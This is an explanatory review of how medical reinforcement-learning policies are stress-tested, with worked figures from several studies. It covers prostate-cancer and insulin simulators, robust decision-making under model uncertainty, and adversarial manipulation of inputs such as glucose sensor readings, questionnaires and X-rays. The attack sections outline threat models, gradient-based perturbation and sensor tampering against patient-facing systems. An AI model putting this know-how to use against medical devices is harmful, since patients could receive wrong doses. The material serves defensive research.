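A simulator lets testers try a policy that departs from past practice without putting patients at risk. It is a program with three parts: equations for how a virtual patient responds to treatment, a model of the instruments that take measurements, and a schedule of events such as meals or clinic visits. The policy receives the simulated measurements and picks a treatment, the equations compute the patient's response, and the cycle repeats.

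A tester can change one part of a patient simulator and leave the others alone, for example by making a blood test read 20% low while the tumour stays the same size. Any loss of performance is then due to that change. *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* uses this approach to measure the causal effect of a shift on a policy over time. But all such results apply to real patients only as far as the simulator's equations do.

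### Adaptive therapy for prostate cancer

*Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough recent stress test of this kind. It concerns abiraterone, a drug for advanced prostate cancer. Abiraterone stops the body making testosterone, which most of the tumour's cells need. Some cells don't need it and so resist the drug. Continuous treatment removes the sensitive cells and leaves the resistant ones free to grow. Adaptive therapy pauses the drug while many sensitive cells are still alive, so that they keep competing with the resistant ones for nutrients and space.

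Doctors track the tumour by measuring prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood. A clinical rule called AT50 pauses abiraterone when PSA falls below half its pretreatment value and resumes it when PSA returns to the pretreatment value. In a pilot trial with 17 patients, median time to progression was more than twice that of a comparison group on continuous treatment.

The simulator uses a model that earlier researchers fitted to the PSA records of 32 patients. S and R are the numbers of sensitive and resistant cells, and u is 1 when the patient is on the drug and 0 otherwise:

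dS/dt = r_S · S · [1 − (S + R) / (κ(1 − 0.95u))]

dR/dt = r_R · R · [1 − (6S + R) / κ]

Here r_S and r_R are the growth rates of sensitive and resistant cells, and κ is the largest number of cells that the available nutrients and space can support. The drug cuts this capacity by 95% for sensitive cells and leaves resistant cells unaffected. The 6 means that one sensitive cell holds back resistant growth as much as six resistant cells would. Adaptive therapy depends heavily on this number, which was estimated from only 32 patients.

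The policy decides whether to give the drug every 28-day month, for up to 65 months. It earns a reward of 1 for each month before progression, which Xie and colleagues define as the tumour reaching 120% of its starting size, on or off treatment. As a safety rule, every policy must treat at the first visit and whenever measured PSA is at or above its starting value. The learned policy is a neural network that can use the patient's whole history of PSA readings and treatments. The team trained it on about a million virtual patients and tested it on 1,000 new ones.

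When the disease behaves exactly as the fitted model assumes (the "nominal model"), mean progression-free time is 50.35 months for the learned policy, 29.58 for AT50 and 15.81 for continuous treatment. The learned policy treats in 30.3% of months and AT50 in 28.7%, so more drug does not explain the learned policy's advantage over AT50. The learned policy switches about twice as often, with 12.9 courses of treatment per patient against 6.2. The harm rate, defined here as the share of patients who progress more than three months earlier than they would under continuous treatment, is 0.2% for the learned policy and 28.4% for AT50.

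### Errors in the PSA reading

The learned policy treats each PSA reading as exact. To see how much this matters, Xie and colleagues added a random error of up to about 20% to every reading, drawn independently each month. The learned policy's result fell from 50.35 to 32.96 months, and its harm rate rose from 0.2% to 14.4%. AT50's result fell to 16.46 months, barely better than continuous treatment, and it harmed 43.8% of patients.

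Part of the damage occurs because the safety rule relies on the same faulty readings. A tumour at 120% of its starting size can give a reading of 98%, so the rule that should restart the drug applies too late.

A second policy, trained with such errors, scored 44.49 months with a harm rate of 2.0% when the readings contained errors. With accurate readings, it scored 45.94 months, 4.4 months less than the first policy.

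Xie and colleagues chose the size of the error to match a published figure of 19%, the smallest change between two PSA tests that doctors can distinguish from normal variation. This probably makes the errors too large. The usual formula for that figure is 1.96 × √2 × the standard deviation of a single reading, so 19% implies a standard deviation of about 7%, whereas errors spread evenly over ±20% have a standard deviation of about 11.5%.

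In another respect the errors may be too mild, because they never last. In *Adaptive therapy under parametric, structural, and measurement uncertainty*, Browning, Crossley and colleagues (2026) fitted a different model to an older prostate cancer trial and allowed PSA to deviate from tumour size for long periods. With one patient's fitted parameters, simulated PSA stayed about 20% low for several months while the tumour did not change. A policy that uses the whole PSA history can average out independent errors but would have much more trouble with persistent ones. Deliberate tampering with a sensor would be worse still, because the attacker would choose errors that cause harm.

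### The robust decision problem

Errors in the disease model itself are harder to handle, because there are many ways for the model to be wrong. The usual approach is to collect the plausible models in an ambiguity set 𝒫 and choose the policy with the best value against the worst of them:

max over π of [ min over P in 𝒫 of V(π, P) ]

V(π, P) is the value of policy π when model P is true. The inner minimum is the policy's worst-case value, which *ORVIT* (2025) calls the *robust value*.

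The earlier vasopressor example shows how this can change a decision. Starting the drug was worth 62 and waiting 44, with recovery of blood pressure worth 80 and non-recovery 20. Suppose the chance of recovery could be from 30% to 80% with the drug and from 35% to 45% without it. The worst case is 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 20 = 38 for the drug and 0.35 × 80 + 0.65 × 20 = 41 for waiting, so the robust choice is to wait. If more data raised the drug's lower limit to 50%, its worst case would be 50 and the robust choice would be to start it.

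Russel and Petrik argue in *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (2018) that the usual ways of building an ambiguity set produce policies that are too cautious to be practical.

For treatment over many steps, one can solve the problem backwards from the last step with the robust Bellman equation, which *Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) credits to Iyengar:

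V_t(s) = max over a of { r(s,a) + min over P in 𝒫(s,a) of Σ P(s′) V_{t+1}(s′) }

At each state s, this picks the action a with the highest sum of immediate reward r and worst-case future value. It requires a "rectangular" set, in which the worst case for each state and action can be chosen separately. For non-rectangular sets, finding the exact worst case is NP-hard even for a single fixed policy, according to *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2024), so no efficient general method is known. Even for rectangular sets, *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2026) points out that the worst-case model usually has no formula and can change whenever the policy changes. Testers therefore often train an adversary to search for it.

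### Training an adversary against a fixed policy

Xie and colleagues built their ambiguity set from 32 variants of the disease, each with its own competition strength (about 2 to 18, compared with the fitted value of 6) and growth rate (within about 28% of the fitted value). Each variant defines a *transition kernel*, the rule that determines next month's tumour from this month's tumour and treatment. The radius is the probability that the adversary chooses the kernel in a given month. Otherwise, the simulator picks one of the 32 at random.

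The search for a worst case goes as follows:

1. Freeze the policy, so that it no longer learns.
2. Create a second neural network, the adversary. Each month it receives the PSA reading, the previous treatment decision, the time elapsed and its own last choice, and it proposes one of the 32 kernels.
3. Run many virtual patients. The adversary's proposal takes effect with a probability equal to the radius.
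4. Reward the adversary for every month of progression-free time the policy loses, and adjust the network accordingly. Xie and colleagues repeated this 2,000 times.
5. Run the trained adversary against the policy on the test patients and record the average result.

The result is only an upper estimate of the policy's robust value, because the true worst case is the minimum over all possible adversaries and training finds only one. If the policy scores 17 months against that adversary, a stronger one might reduce the score to 14, but the true worst case can't be above 17, apart from sampling error.

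AT50's results suggest that the search sometimes misses the worst case. It scored 19.04 months at radius 0 and 19.13 at radius 0.1. An adversary at radius 0.1 could match the 19.04 by proposing kernels at random, so the true worst case at that radius can't be higher. The difference is small enough to be sampling noise, but if it isn't, training produced an adversary that does less harm than random proposals would.

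The team produced robust policies at three training radii, updating the adversary network four times for each update of the policy network. The table shows the policy trained at radius 0.25 and gives mean progression-free months, with harm rates in brackets. The held-out kernels are 32 further variants not used to train the policies.

| Condition | Learned policy | Trained against shifts | AT50 | Continuous treatment |
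|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal model | 50.35 (0.2%) | 48.77 (0.0%) | 29.58 (28.4%) | 15.81 |
| Training kernels, radius 0 | 45.74 (8.9%) | 53.31 (1.0%) | 19.04 (44.4%) | 16.11 |
| Training kernels, radius 0.25 | 39.12 (12.2%) | 46.57 (1.3%) | 17.92 (45.9%) | 15.68 |
| Training kernels, radius 0.5 | 30.98 (18.2%) | 38.44 (1.2%) | 15.51 (51.1%) | 14.56 |
| Training kernels, radius 1 | 17.46 (29.1%) | 23.26 (0.6%) | 11.65 (65.1%) | 12.72 |
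| Held-out kernels, radius 0 | 47.26 (8.6%) | 54.21 (1.7%) | 20.23 (43.6%) | 16.81 |
| Held-out kernels, radius 0.25 | 39.30 (13.6%) | 46.87 (0.8%) | 18.80 (46.1%) | 16.32 |
| Held-out kernels, radius 0.5 | 29.60 (19.9%) | 36.55 (0.5%) | 16.96 (49.8%) | 15.27 |
| Held-out kernels, radius 1 | 17.44 (20.4%) | 19.36 (0.1%) | 12.11 (63.1%) | 13.31 |

The original learned policy loses almost five months at radius 0, where there is no adversary. The disease is slightly easier to control there because the variants have stronger competition on average, and both continuous treatment and the robust policy do better than in the nominal model. The original policy had become tuned to one pair of parameter values.

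Robust training lowered the score in the nominal model by 1.58 to 2.22 months, depending on the training radius. The gain at matching radii on the training kernels was 7 to 9 months, so the trade-off looks worthwhile. The robust policy also outperformed the original under PSA errors, which it had not been trained on, scoring 38.65 months against 32.96. The policy trained on PSA errors scored higher still, at 44.49 months. Xie and colleagues report no policy trained on both problems at once, though a hospital would presumably want one.

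The robust policy's advantage is less certain at the extreme radius of 1, where it leads the original by 5.8 months on the training kernels but only 1.9 on the held-out ones. Continuous treatment does slightly better on the held-out kernels, so they don't seem to be harsher overall, and the robust policy may have partly overfitted to the 32 variants it trained on. Scores at this radius also vary with the random seed used in training. Three copies of the original policy, trained from different seeds, all scored between 50.3 and 50.4 months in the nominal model, but 14.87, 15.97 and 21.53 at radius 1.

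It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the adversary. The policy trained at radius 0.1, where the adversary controlled only a tenth of the months, did about as well as the others up to a test radius of 0.25. Random variation in the disease may therefore account for most of the benefit, but checking this would require a policy trained on random variation alone, which the study does not include.

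### When withholding treatment scores as well

The study's most useful lesson may be in an appendix. Browning and colleagues count progression only when the tumour is above the threshold and growing *under treatment*. Xie and colleagues retrained their policy for a version of this definition, and all three copies scored 53.79 months. A rule that withholds the drug whenever the safety rule permits, and makes no other use of PSA, scored the same. AT50 scored 52.60 months.

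Under this definition, growth during a break never counts against a policy, and the safety rule restarts the drug before the tumour is large enough to count, so a learned policy has nothing left to improve. Someone who compared the learned policy only with continuous treatment would have reported a gain of 38 months and missed this. Luo and colleagues' advice to include trivial baselines applies to simulators as much as to past records.

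Changing the definition also raises AT50 from 29.58 to 52.60 months, so AT50 does worse than the learned policy mostly because tumours regrow past 120% during a break. In this model, sensitive cells with plenty of room can grow by almost 80% between monthly visits, and AT50 does not restart the drug until PSA returns to its starting value. A rule that restarted it earlier, for instance at 70%, might close much of the gap. Xie and colleagues did not test such a rule, so their results are stronger evidence against AT50's thresholds than for a neural network.

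Measuring a different outcome can even reverse the ranking. Browning and colleagues found that AT50 delayed progression in about 95% of the simulated cases that progressed. They then added a simple model of metastasis, the spread of the cancer, with a risk that grows with the tumour's surface area. Adaptive therapy deliberately keeps a larger tumour, so continuous treatment now did better. For one patient, AT50 was almost certain to delay progression but had only a 27% chance of delaying metastasis, a trade-off that the progression-free figures would not have revealed. Browning and colleagues chose the rate of metastasis for illustration, and a lower rate could favour AT50 again.

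### Insulin dosing

Diabetes has the most established patient simulators. In type 1 diabetes, the body makes too little insulin, so patients need it from a pump or injections. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages the body over years, and too much can cause dangerously low glucose within hours. Automated systems read a glucose sensor under the skin every few minutes and adjust the pump. The usual outcome measure is time in range, the share of time glucose spends between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

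*The Stationarity Bias* (2026) describes the UVA/Padova simulator as the only one that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts for preclinical tests of such systems. The FDA allows it in place of animal trials, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (2020).

*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control* (2022) tested policies on 30 virtual patients. In 13.3% of test runs, one policy trained by trial and error in the simulator drove glucose below 10 or above 1,000 mg/dL, levels that would kill a real patient. The best policy, trained on recorded data, had no such failures and kept glucose in range 65.3% of the time, compared with 61.6% for a standard controller.

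The study then tested this policy against everyday faults. Losing the sensor signal once or twice a day, for up to half an hour, reduced time in range by about 7 points, probably because the researchers had filled each gap with the target glucose value, which the policy could not distinguish from a real reading. This problem is easy to fix once found. In another test, patients overestimated their carbohydrates by up to 40% and so took too much insulin at meals. Time in range rose because the extra insulin flattened the peaks after eating, but the risk of low glucose also rose, so a tester who looked only at time in range would have concluded that the error was good for patients.

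Changing the patient reduced performance more than most of these faults did. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) used eight methods designed to respect safety limits, training each policy on a single virtual patient and testing it on nine others. Seven of the methods lost between 8 and 13 percentage points of time in range, typically falling from about 86% to 75%. The eighth stayed under 40% on every patient. Training on one patient is an extreme choice, so these results are weak evidence of how much a policy trained on hundreds would lose. They do show that meeting a safety limit in training does not guarantee meeting it on a new patient.

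Kwon and colleagues recovered some of the loss with a "shield", a separate model that forecasts glucose for each action the policy could take and steers the policy away from those that lead out of range. In type 2 diabetes treated with a pump, the shield added about 14 points for the two methods that benefited most. A simpler shield with fixed rules often made things worse because it alternated between correcting high glucose with too much insulin and correcting the resulting low with food. However, the forecasting model was trained on the same simulator used to test it, and Kwon and colleagues warn that an unannounced meal could invalidate its forecasts.

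*DiabAgent* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) focuses on missed meals and faulty equipment. Its simulator has 212 three-day tasks in which language models operate an insulin pump. The tasks combine events such as exercise, illness, sensor errors and leaks, much like hazard scenarios written by experts. Scores run from 0 to 100 and combine time in a narrow glucose range, time with low glucose and glucose variability. Claude Opus 5.5, making decisions once an hour, averaged 73.5. OpenAPS, an open-source controller that acts every 15 minutes, averaged 71.2, and the other four language models scored lower than OpenAPS.

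Two individual cases are more informative than these averages. In one, a nine-year-old girl missed breakfast after her insulin dose and then exercised, while her sensor read too high. The model checked her glucose with a fingerstick meter, which read 50 mg/dL when the sensor had shown about 94. The model then gave her sugar. It retained the error in memory and checked again the next morning. Her glucose was below 70 mg/dL for 3.5% of the time, compared with 11% under OpenAPS.

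In the other, a teenage girl's infusion site leaked, so most of her insulin never reached her. The model replaced the infusion set after almost 13 hours, which fixed the problem. When the leak came back on each of the next two days, the model attributed the problem to food or changing insulin needs and kept ordering more insulin, even though it had found the right explanation the first time. It scored 47, compared with 66 for OpenAPS. An average over 212 tasks would hide a failure like this.

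### Bioreactors

The same problem arises in making medicines. A bioreactor is a tank in which living cells produce a drug such as penicillin, and a control policy sets conditions such as their feeding rate. Engineers usually train the policy on a mathematical model of the process, and the difference between that model and the real tank is called plant-model mismatch.

One solution is to train on many models instead of one. *Reinforcement learning for robust dynamic metabolic control* (2025) does this by randomly varying the model's parameters during training, a technique called domain randomisation. Like training the prostate cancer policy at radius 0, this aims for good average performance across the models rather than the best worst case. *Reinforcement learning for efficient and robust multi-setpoint and multi-trajectory tracking in bioprocesses* (2025) recommends also building uncertainty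 about starting conditions and parameters into the model used for testing.

Another solution is to correct the policy on the real equipment. *Reinforcement Learning for Batch Bioprocess Optimization* (2019) first trains a neural network on an imperfect model and then retrains only its last layers on the true system. Keeping the other layers fixed reduces the new data needed, which matters because each new sample requires a production run. A third solution is to use two controllers. *Applications of Machine Learning in Biopharmaceutical Process Development and Manufacturing* (2023) reviews a system in which one controller makes the long-term plan and the other follows it over short periods, correcting for disturbances and model errors.

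Medical policies depend much more on an accurate simulator than policies that control production tanks do, because a doctor can't let a policy learn from its mistakes on patients. An engineer can reasonably let a policy learn in the real tank, where a mistake spoils a batch and costs money.

### What a simulator cannot reveal

A tester can vary only what a simulator's equations contain. The insulin simulator in the 2022 study leaves out stress, physical activity and illness, all of which change how much insulin a patient needs. Its virtual patients also have no sex or ethnicity, so no test in it can show that a policy works worse for one sex or ethnic group. In the prostate cancer study, all 64 variants of the disease share the same two equations. None of them covers the possibility that resistant cells respond to abiraterone or that sensitive cells become resistant.

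A good fit to past data does not rule this out. Browning and colleagues generated artificial data from a disease in which the drug halves the growth of resistant cells, then fitted a model that assumes the drug has no effect on them. The model matched the data well under adaptive therapy but gave unreliable predictions for continuous treatment and for a fixed on-off schedule, because the fitted growth rate is an average weighted by time on and off the drug. If resistant cells grow by 1% a day off the drug and 0.5% on it, and the patient is on it 30% of the time, the fitted rate is 0.85%. Under continuous treatment the true rate is 0.5%, so the model overstates resistant growth by 70%. Such errors appear under new schedules, which a learned policy is likely to use.

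More data from adaptive therapy may not help much. The treatment works by keeping resistant cells rare, so the better it works, the harder it is to estimate from the PSA record how fast those cells grow, and that rate determines whether the patient will relapse.

Repeating a test in a simulator with different equations is only a partial check, because the two simulators can agree and still share the same omissions. *Glycemic Safety Tube* (2026) tested a hand-designed insulin controller this way. It first varied the virtual patients' physiology and meals in the simple glucose model used to design the controller, then tested the controller in a more complex model.

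The other check is to compare the simulator with real patients. In the pilot trial of adaptive therapy, patients on AT50 were off abiraterone 46% of the time, while in the simulator AT50 withholds the drug in 71% of months. Part of this difference may be because the simulation ends at regrowth that the trial's doctors would have gone on treating, but the difference is large enough to cast doubt on the simulated number of months for any policy. Results from the first fully randomised trial of adaptive therapy are due in 2027.

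## Manipulated inputs at the moment of decision

Researchers test how deliberate tampering affects a trained policy by changing its inputs, such as a glucose reading, an X-ray image or an answer to a question, while keeping the policy itself fixed.

### The threat model

A threat model is a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2024) gives one for software that predicts a diabetic patient's glucose and recommends insulin. The attacker wants to harm one patient by making the software predict high glucose when it is normal or low, so that it recommends insulin the patient doesn't need. They can alter the sensor's glucose readings, and can see but not alter the patient's meals and insulin doses. They don't know the prediction model's internal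 structure, which makes this a "black-box" attack. In a "white-box" attack, the attacker knows everything about the prediction model.

People may manipulate inputs for gain more often than for sabotage, though sabotage is more alarming. A patient who wants a controlled drug has a reason to exaggerate pain to software that helps decide prescriptions. A clinic that earns more for sicker patients has a reason to make them look sicker. Both enter data as part of their ordinary role, so they don't need to break into the system. But they usually know little about the model and would have to learn by trial and error which inputs get the result they want.

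### Searching for the worst small change

The attacker's problem is to find the change δ that solves

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ C

Here x is the true input, f the model and y the correct answer. L is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. The budget ε limits the size of the change, often measured as the largest change to any single value in x. C is the set of medically possible inputs, a constraint that tests on images usually leave out. A treatment policy often has no known correct answer, so testers can set y to the action the policy would have chosen without the attack.

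The simplest way to look for a harmful δ is the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

The gradient ∇ₓL shows whether raising each input would increase or decrease the error. The method moves every input by the full ε in the direction that increases the error, in one step. Stronger methods take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each.

A risk score might multiply each of 50 inputs by 0.1 and add the results. If every input moves by 0.1 in a random direction, the changes mostly cancel and the score typically shifts by about 0.07. An attacker who chooses the directions can shift it by 0.5, about seven times as far. This ratio grows as the square root of the number of inputs, so for an image with 150,000 pixel values it would be nearly 400.

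*Actor Critic with Experience Replay-based automatic treatment planning for prostate cancer* (Abrar, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) tests the one-step method on two reinforcement-learning policies that plan radiotherapy. Each policy adjusts the settings of planning software, one at a time, until the plan treats the prostate and spares the bladder and rectum. Its input is 300 numbers describing how much of each organ receives each dose. The team attacked 30 plans, using three different limits on how much the input could be changed.

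| Budget ε | Attacks that succeeded, new policy | Attacks that succeeded, older policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0% | 30% |
| 0.01 | 3.3% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 53.3% | 93.3% |

The new policy usually favoured its first choice over its second by a wide margin. The older one rated them almost equally, so a small change to the input was enough to swap them. The table also shows that the attack did worse against the older policy with a budget of 0.1 than with 0.01. Every change allowed at 0.01 is also allowed at 0.1, so the strongest possible attack would not have done worse, and the success rates are therefore lower bounds. With only 30 plans, zero successes is also compatible with a true rate of almost 10%.

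### Why errors compound and timing matters

Abrar and colleagues attacked a single adjustment, but a plan takes many. Damage can build up over a sequence of decisions because the attack deceives only the policy, as *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary* (2024) points out, while the patient's true condition keeps responding to the policy's actions.

In the earlier vasopressor example, blood pressure has a 70% chance of recovering with the drug and a 40% chance without it. This example extends to three such decisions in a row if we assume that pressure stays up once it has recovered. With correct readings, 2.7% of patients still have low pressure at the end. If an attacker makes the pressure look adequate once, so that the policy withholds the drug, the figure is 5.4%. If the attacker does this all three times, it is 21.6%.

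Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, give a recursion for a policy's value under the worst such attack:

Q(s,a) = E[ r(s,a) + γ · min over a′ in A(s′) of Q(s′,a′) ]

A(s′) is the set of actions the attacker can induce in the next state s′ by altering the input within the budget. This resembles the robust Bellman equation used for uncertain disease models, but here the disease progresses normally and the worst case is taken over the actions in A(s′).

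Two policies with the same value in normal conditions can have very different values under attack. Liang and colleagues give the example of two routes home, one of which passes close to a bomb. A medical equivalent might be an insulin policy that keeps glucose just above the danger level, where one wrong dose is enough to cause harm.

Timing matters because some actions are hard to undo. *GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024), a study of secure insulin delivery, notes that injected insulin can take up to six hours to absorb fully and cannot be removed. A false high reading that triggers a large dose can therefore do lasting harm even if the next reading, five minutes later, is correct, whereas a false low reading that delays a dose by five minutes does very little harm.

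### Changes that a real patient could show

Small changes to pixels are usually invisible and break no obvious rule, but a nurse or a simple software check would reject a medical record that listed a heart rate of 900 or a pregnant man. A realistic attack on medical records has to keep each value within its possible range and consistent with the other values and over time. For example, a glucose reading of 200 mg/dL is ordinary, but a jump from 90 to 200 in five minutes is hardly possible.

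Tests can easily produce inputs that could not occur in practice. The 300 numbers in the radiotherapy study form three curves that can only fall as the dose rises. Moving neighbouring points by 0.1 in opposite directions can make a curve rise, which is impossible for a real plan, and the attack formula does not prevent this.

Liu (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems*, made the most explicit attempt to keep manipulated inputs plausible, using 247 rules to check and repair the altered answers. The system asks a person up to eight questions and predicts whether they will die within four years. One network, trained by reinforcement learning, picks the next question, and another makes the prediction. The data were 182,630 responses to an American health survey. Liu ran six white-box attack methods at seven budgets, each on 1,000 people whom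 the system had classified correctly.

The attacks changed the prediction for 18% to 37% of people at the smallest budget, 0.1, and for 57% to 91% at the largest, 2.0, depending on the method. The one-step method was the weakest and took about 0.06 seconds per attack, while the strongest, which combines several methods, took 47 seconds. Liu's headline figures of 33% to 65% are averages over all seven budgets and mean little, because at 2.0 an attacker can move any answer from one end of its scale to the other. Even at 0.3, an attacker can change a person's recorded age by ten years.

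The plausibility checks are weaker than the reported success rate suggests. Liu's figure of 97.6% for generating clinically plausible inputs means that 41 of the 42 combinations of method and budget passed an initial range check. Only 35 preserved the expected correlations. Some of the example rules concern glucose and blood pressure, which are not among the 50 survey items the system used. Other rules, such as one that caps systolic blood pressure at 140 for anyone under 60, would reject real people.

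The budgets are also a problem because most of the 50 items are yes-or-no, apparently coded as −1 and 1. A change of 0.1 turns a "no" into −0.9, which no one can give as an answer, and turning it into a "yes" requires a change of 2.0. The results at small budgets therefore probably reflect the network more than what a dishonest person could achieve. A better test would let the attacker flip one or two answers completely and leave the rest unchanged.

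### A chest X-ray audit

Gabriel and Yusuf (2026), in *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, ran a white-box test on a network that sorts chest X-rays into COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal. They trained it on 600 images and tested it on 150. Accuracy fell from 89.3% on unaltered images to 62.0% after a one-step attack at the smallest perturbation limit they tried, which allows each pixel to change by at most 2.1% of the brightness range.

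A sample of 150 is enough to show that this network was much less accurate under attack. The 95% interval for its accuracy under attack is 54.2% to 69.8%. Gabriel and Yusuf give no interval for the unaltered images, but the standard calculation gives about 83% to 93%, which is well above the interval under attack.

The sample is too small for finer conclusions. Accuracy fell by 36 points on normal X-rays, which Gabriel and Yusuf call the most alarming finding, compared with 28 for COVID-19 and 20 for other pneumonia. Each class had only 50 images, so the true accuracy behind the 42% measured on normal X-rays could be anywhere from about 29% to 56%, and the order of the three classes could be chance. Accuracy was slightly higher at the next budget up, at 64.0%, but the difference could be only three images. The audit also can't show how small a change would be harmless, because even the smallest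 budget lowered accuracy so much.

The other limitation is that the results come from one network trained on very little data, which more test images would not fix. The network reached 100% accuracy on its training images, which suggests it may have memorised them. A hospital product trained on far more images could be more robust or just as fragile.

### Glucose sensors and insulin pumps

In a 2024 study, Elnawawy and colleagues carried out the attack from their threat model on a published glucose predictor, using records from six patients. They replaced sensor readings with values from 125 to 499 mg/dL for a fasting patient, or 180 to 499 mg/dL after a meal. In some cases, the predictor then classified every normal reading as high.

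The lower limits of 125 and 180 are the same thresholds the study used to define high glucose, so the attacker was feeding the predictor readings that were already high. Any predictor that relies on its sensor should predict high glucose from such readings. The result mostly shows how much harm false sensor readings can do, and is weak evidence of a flaw in the network. The attack is still a serious problem for the patient, who would get the wrong insulin dose whether or not the network is flawed.

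An attacker could also try to stay within a pump's safety limits. *ReLUSyn* (2021) models an attacker who targets a learned insulin controller with 74 inputs and tries to make it give repeated doses just under the permitted maximum. A limit on the total dose over several hours could stop this, but a limit on single doses would not.

Venugopalan and colleagues built a system that runs a learned model alongside a simple controller that reacts only to current measurements. The learned model can get ahead of the simple controller by at most three hours' worth of background insulin, the amount a person needs without eating. They tested this limit on 21 virtual patients with a model designed to give ten times the right dose.

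| | Average time in range |
|---|---|
| Sound model, no limit | 88.4% |
| Sound model, with limit | 86.8% |
| Simple controller alone | 82.5% |
| Tenfold overdosing, no limit | 0% |
| Tenfold overdosing, with limit | 78.2% |

The limit lowers the average by 1.6 points when the model is sound and prevents otherwise certain death when it overdoses, which is an excellent trade. However, the average for the overdosing model with the limit doesn't show how much of the remaining 22% of the time was spent with dangerously low glucose.

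The system also depends on nobody tampering with the sensor. The simple controller uses the same readings as the learned model, so a false high reading would cause errors in both, and the limit protects patients much less from bad inputs than from a bad model.

### Defences and what they cost

Adversarial training generates attacks while the model is learning and trains it to respond correctly to them. *ROAST* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2026), later work by the same group, says that this often reduces performance on unaltered inputs. The prostate cancer policy that Xie and colleagues trained on faulty blood tests had a similar drop in performance. Adversarial training also works best against the attacks it includes. *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (2024) calls it a sufficient defence against known attacks, which leaves open how well it works against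 new ones.

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee against every attack up to a certain size. The system adds random noise to the input many times, runs the model on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the most common answer has probability p, no change smaller than

r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Suppose a sepsis alert depends on heart rate, the noise has a standard deviation of 10 beats per minute, and 90% of the noisy copies give "no alert". Then r = 10 × 1.28, and no change of less than 12.8 beats can trigger the alert. (In practice, p is an estimate from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee holds with a stated confidence.) More noise gives a larger guarantee but hides more real information. With this much noise, the system would struggle to notice a genuine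 rise of 10 beats.

Guaranteeing each action of a treatment policy separately is not enough because, as Liang and colleagues point out, an action can look safe now and still lead to a state where the next attack is devastating. They cite work that extends smoothing to whole policies, but describe it as mostly theoretical. These guarantees also fit medical data poorly because a plausible change can be very large. A certificate that covers changes of up to 10 mg/dL does not protect against an attacker who changes a glucose reading from 90 to 200.

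Plausibility checks suit this problem better. An anomaly detector learns what normal data look like and flags inputs that don't fit before they reach the model. In 2026, Elnawawy and colleagues tested five detectors on glucose, mortality and sepsis data. Their method trains the detector only on data from the patients whom attacks affected least, plus examples of attacks on them. Among the other patients, this raised the average share of altered inputs that the detectors caught from 65% to 71%, so they still missed 29%.

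False alarms may be a bigger obstacle. Four of the five detectors were set to mark about half of their training data as abnormal. This is reasonable when half of the data are attacks, but the comparison versions were trained only on genuine readings. With a sensor that reports every five minutes, they would raise roughly 144 false alarms a day. Real attacks are rare, so even a detector that flagged far fewer readings would mostly raise false alarms.

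None of the attacks in that study tried to avoid the detector. Elnawawy and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew about it could look for changes that fool the model and also appear normal, and might go undetected more often. The reported detection rates therefore apply only to attackers who don't know about the detector.

*Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020) describes an adversary trained to play against strong policies in games between simulated humanoid robots. It beat them by flailing on the ground in front of them. Gleave's team then retrained one of the losing policies against a mixture of this adversary and a normal opponent. The retrained policy learned to withstand the adversary and got only slightly worse at normal games. But when the team used the same attack method on the retrained policy, they found a new adversary that won by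 tripping its opponent.

The X-ray audit also tested two defences, but without designing an attack against either. Blurring the attacked images lowered accuracy from 61.3% to 34.7%, about the same as random guessing among three classes. Taking a majority vote over five shifted or flipped copies raised it to 72.7%, though an attack aimed at the vote might have undone some of that gain. Gabriel and Yusuf don't report how either defence performed on unaltered images. Blurring probably ruins accuracy on those too, since the network had never trained on blurred images. Gabriel and Yusuf also describe a brief round of adversarial training but give no result for it.

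### Are these attacks realistic in a hospital?

There are good reasons to doubt that attackers would manipulate a model's inputs in practice. Gleave writes that attackers can rarely modify a system's inputs directly. Liu, and separately Gabriel and Yusuf, list the white-box assumption as a limitation of their own studies, since outsiders seldom have access to a medical model's parameters. Someone who can alter hospital data could often harm a patient more simply by changing a drug order.

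Some attackers already have the access they need, including patients who answer questionnaires about themselves. Others might influence a reading without touching a device, as in Venugopalan and colleagues' example of someone who controls the carbohydrates in a patient's food. Manufacturers also don't seem to have made attacks impossible. When Elnawawy and colleagues reviewed 20 AI devices cleared for the American market in 2024, they identified no cybersecurity guideline for 11 of them.

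The more common reply is that attacks reveal weaknesses that ordinary errors can also expose. Gleave's results partly support this, because the adversary won by moving in ways the victim had not learned to handle, without directly altering the victim's inputs. *Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) makes the connection explicit for insulin. It treats the difference between the carbohydrates a patient announces and those they eat as an adversary's choice, although the difference usually comes from a bad guess.

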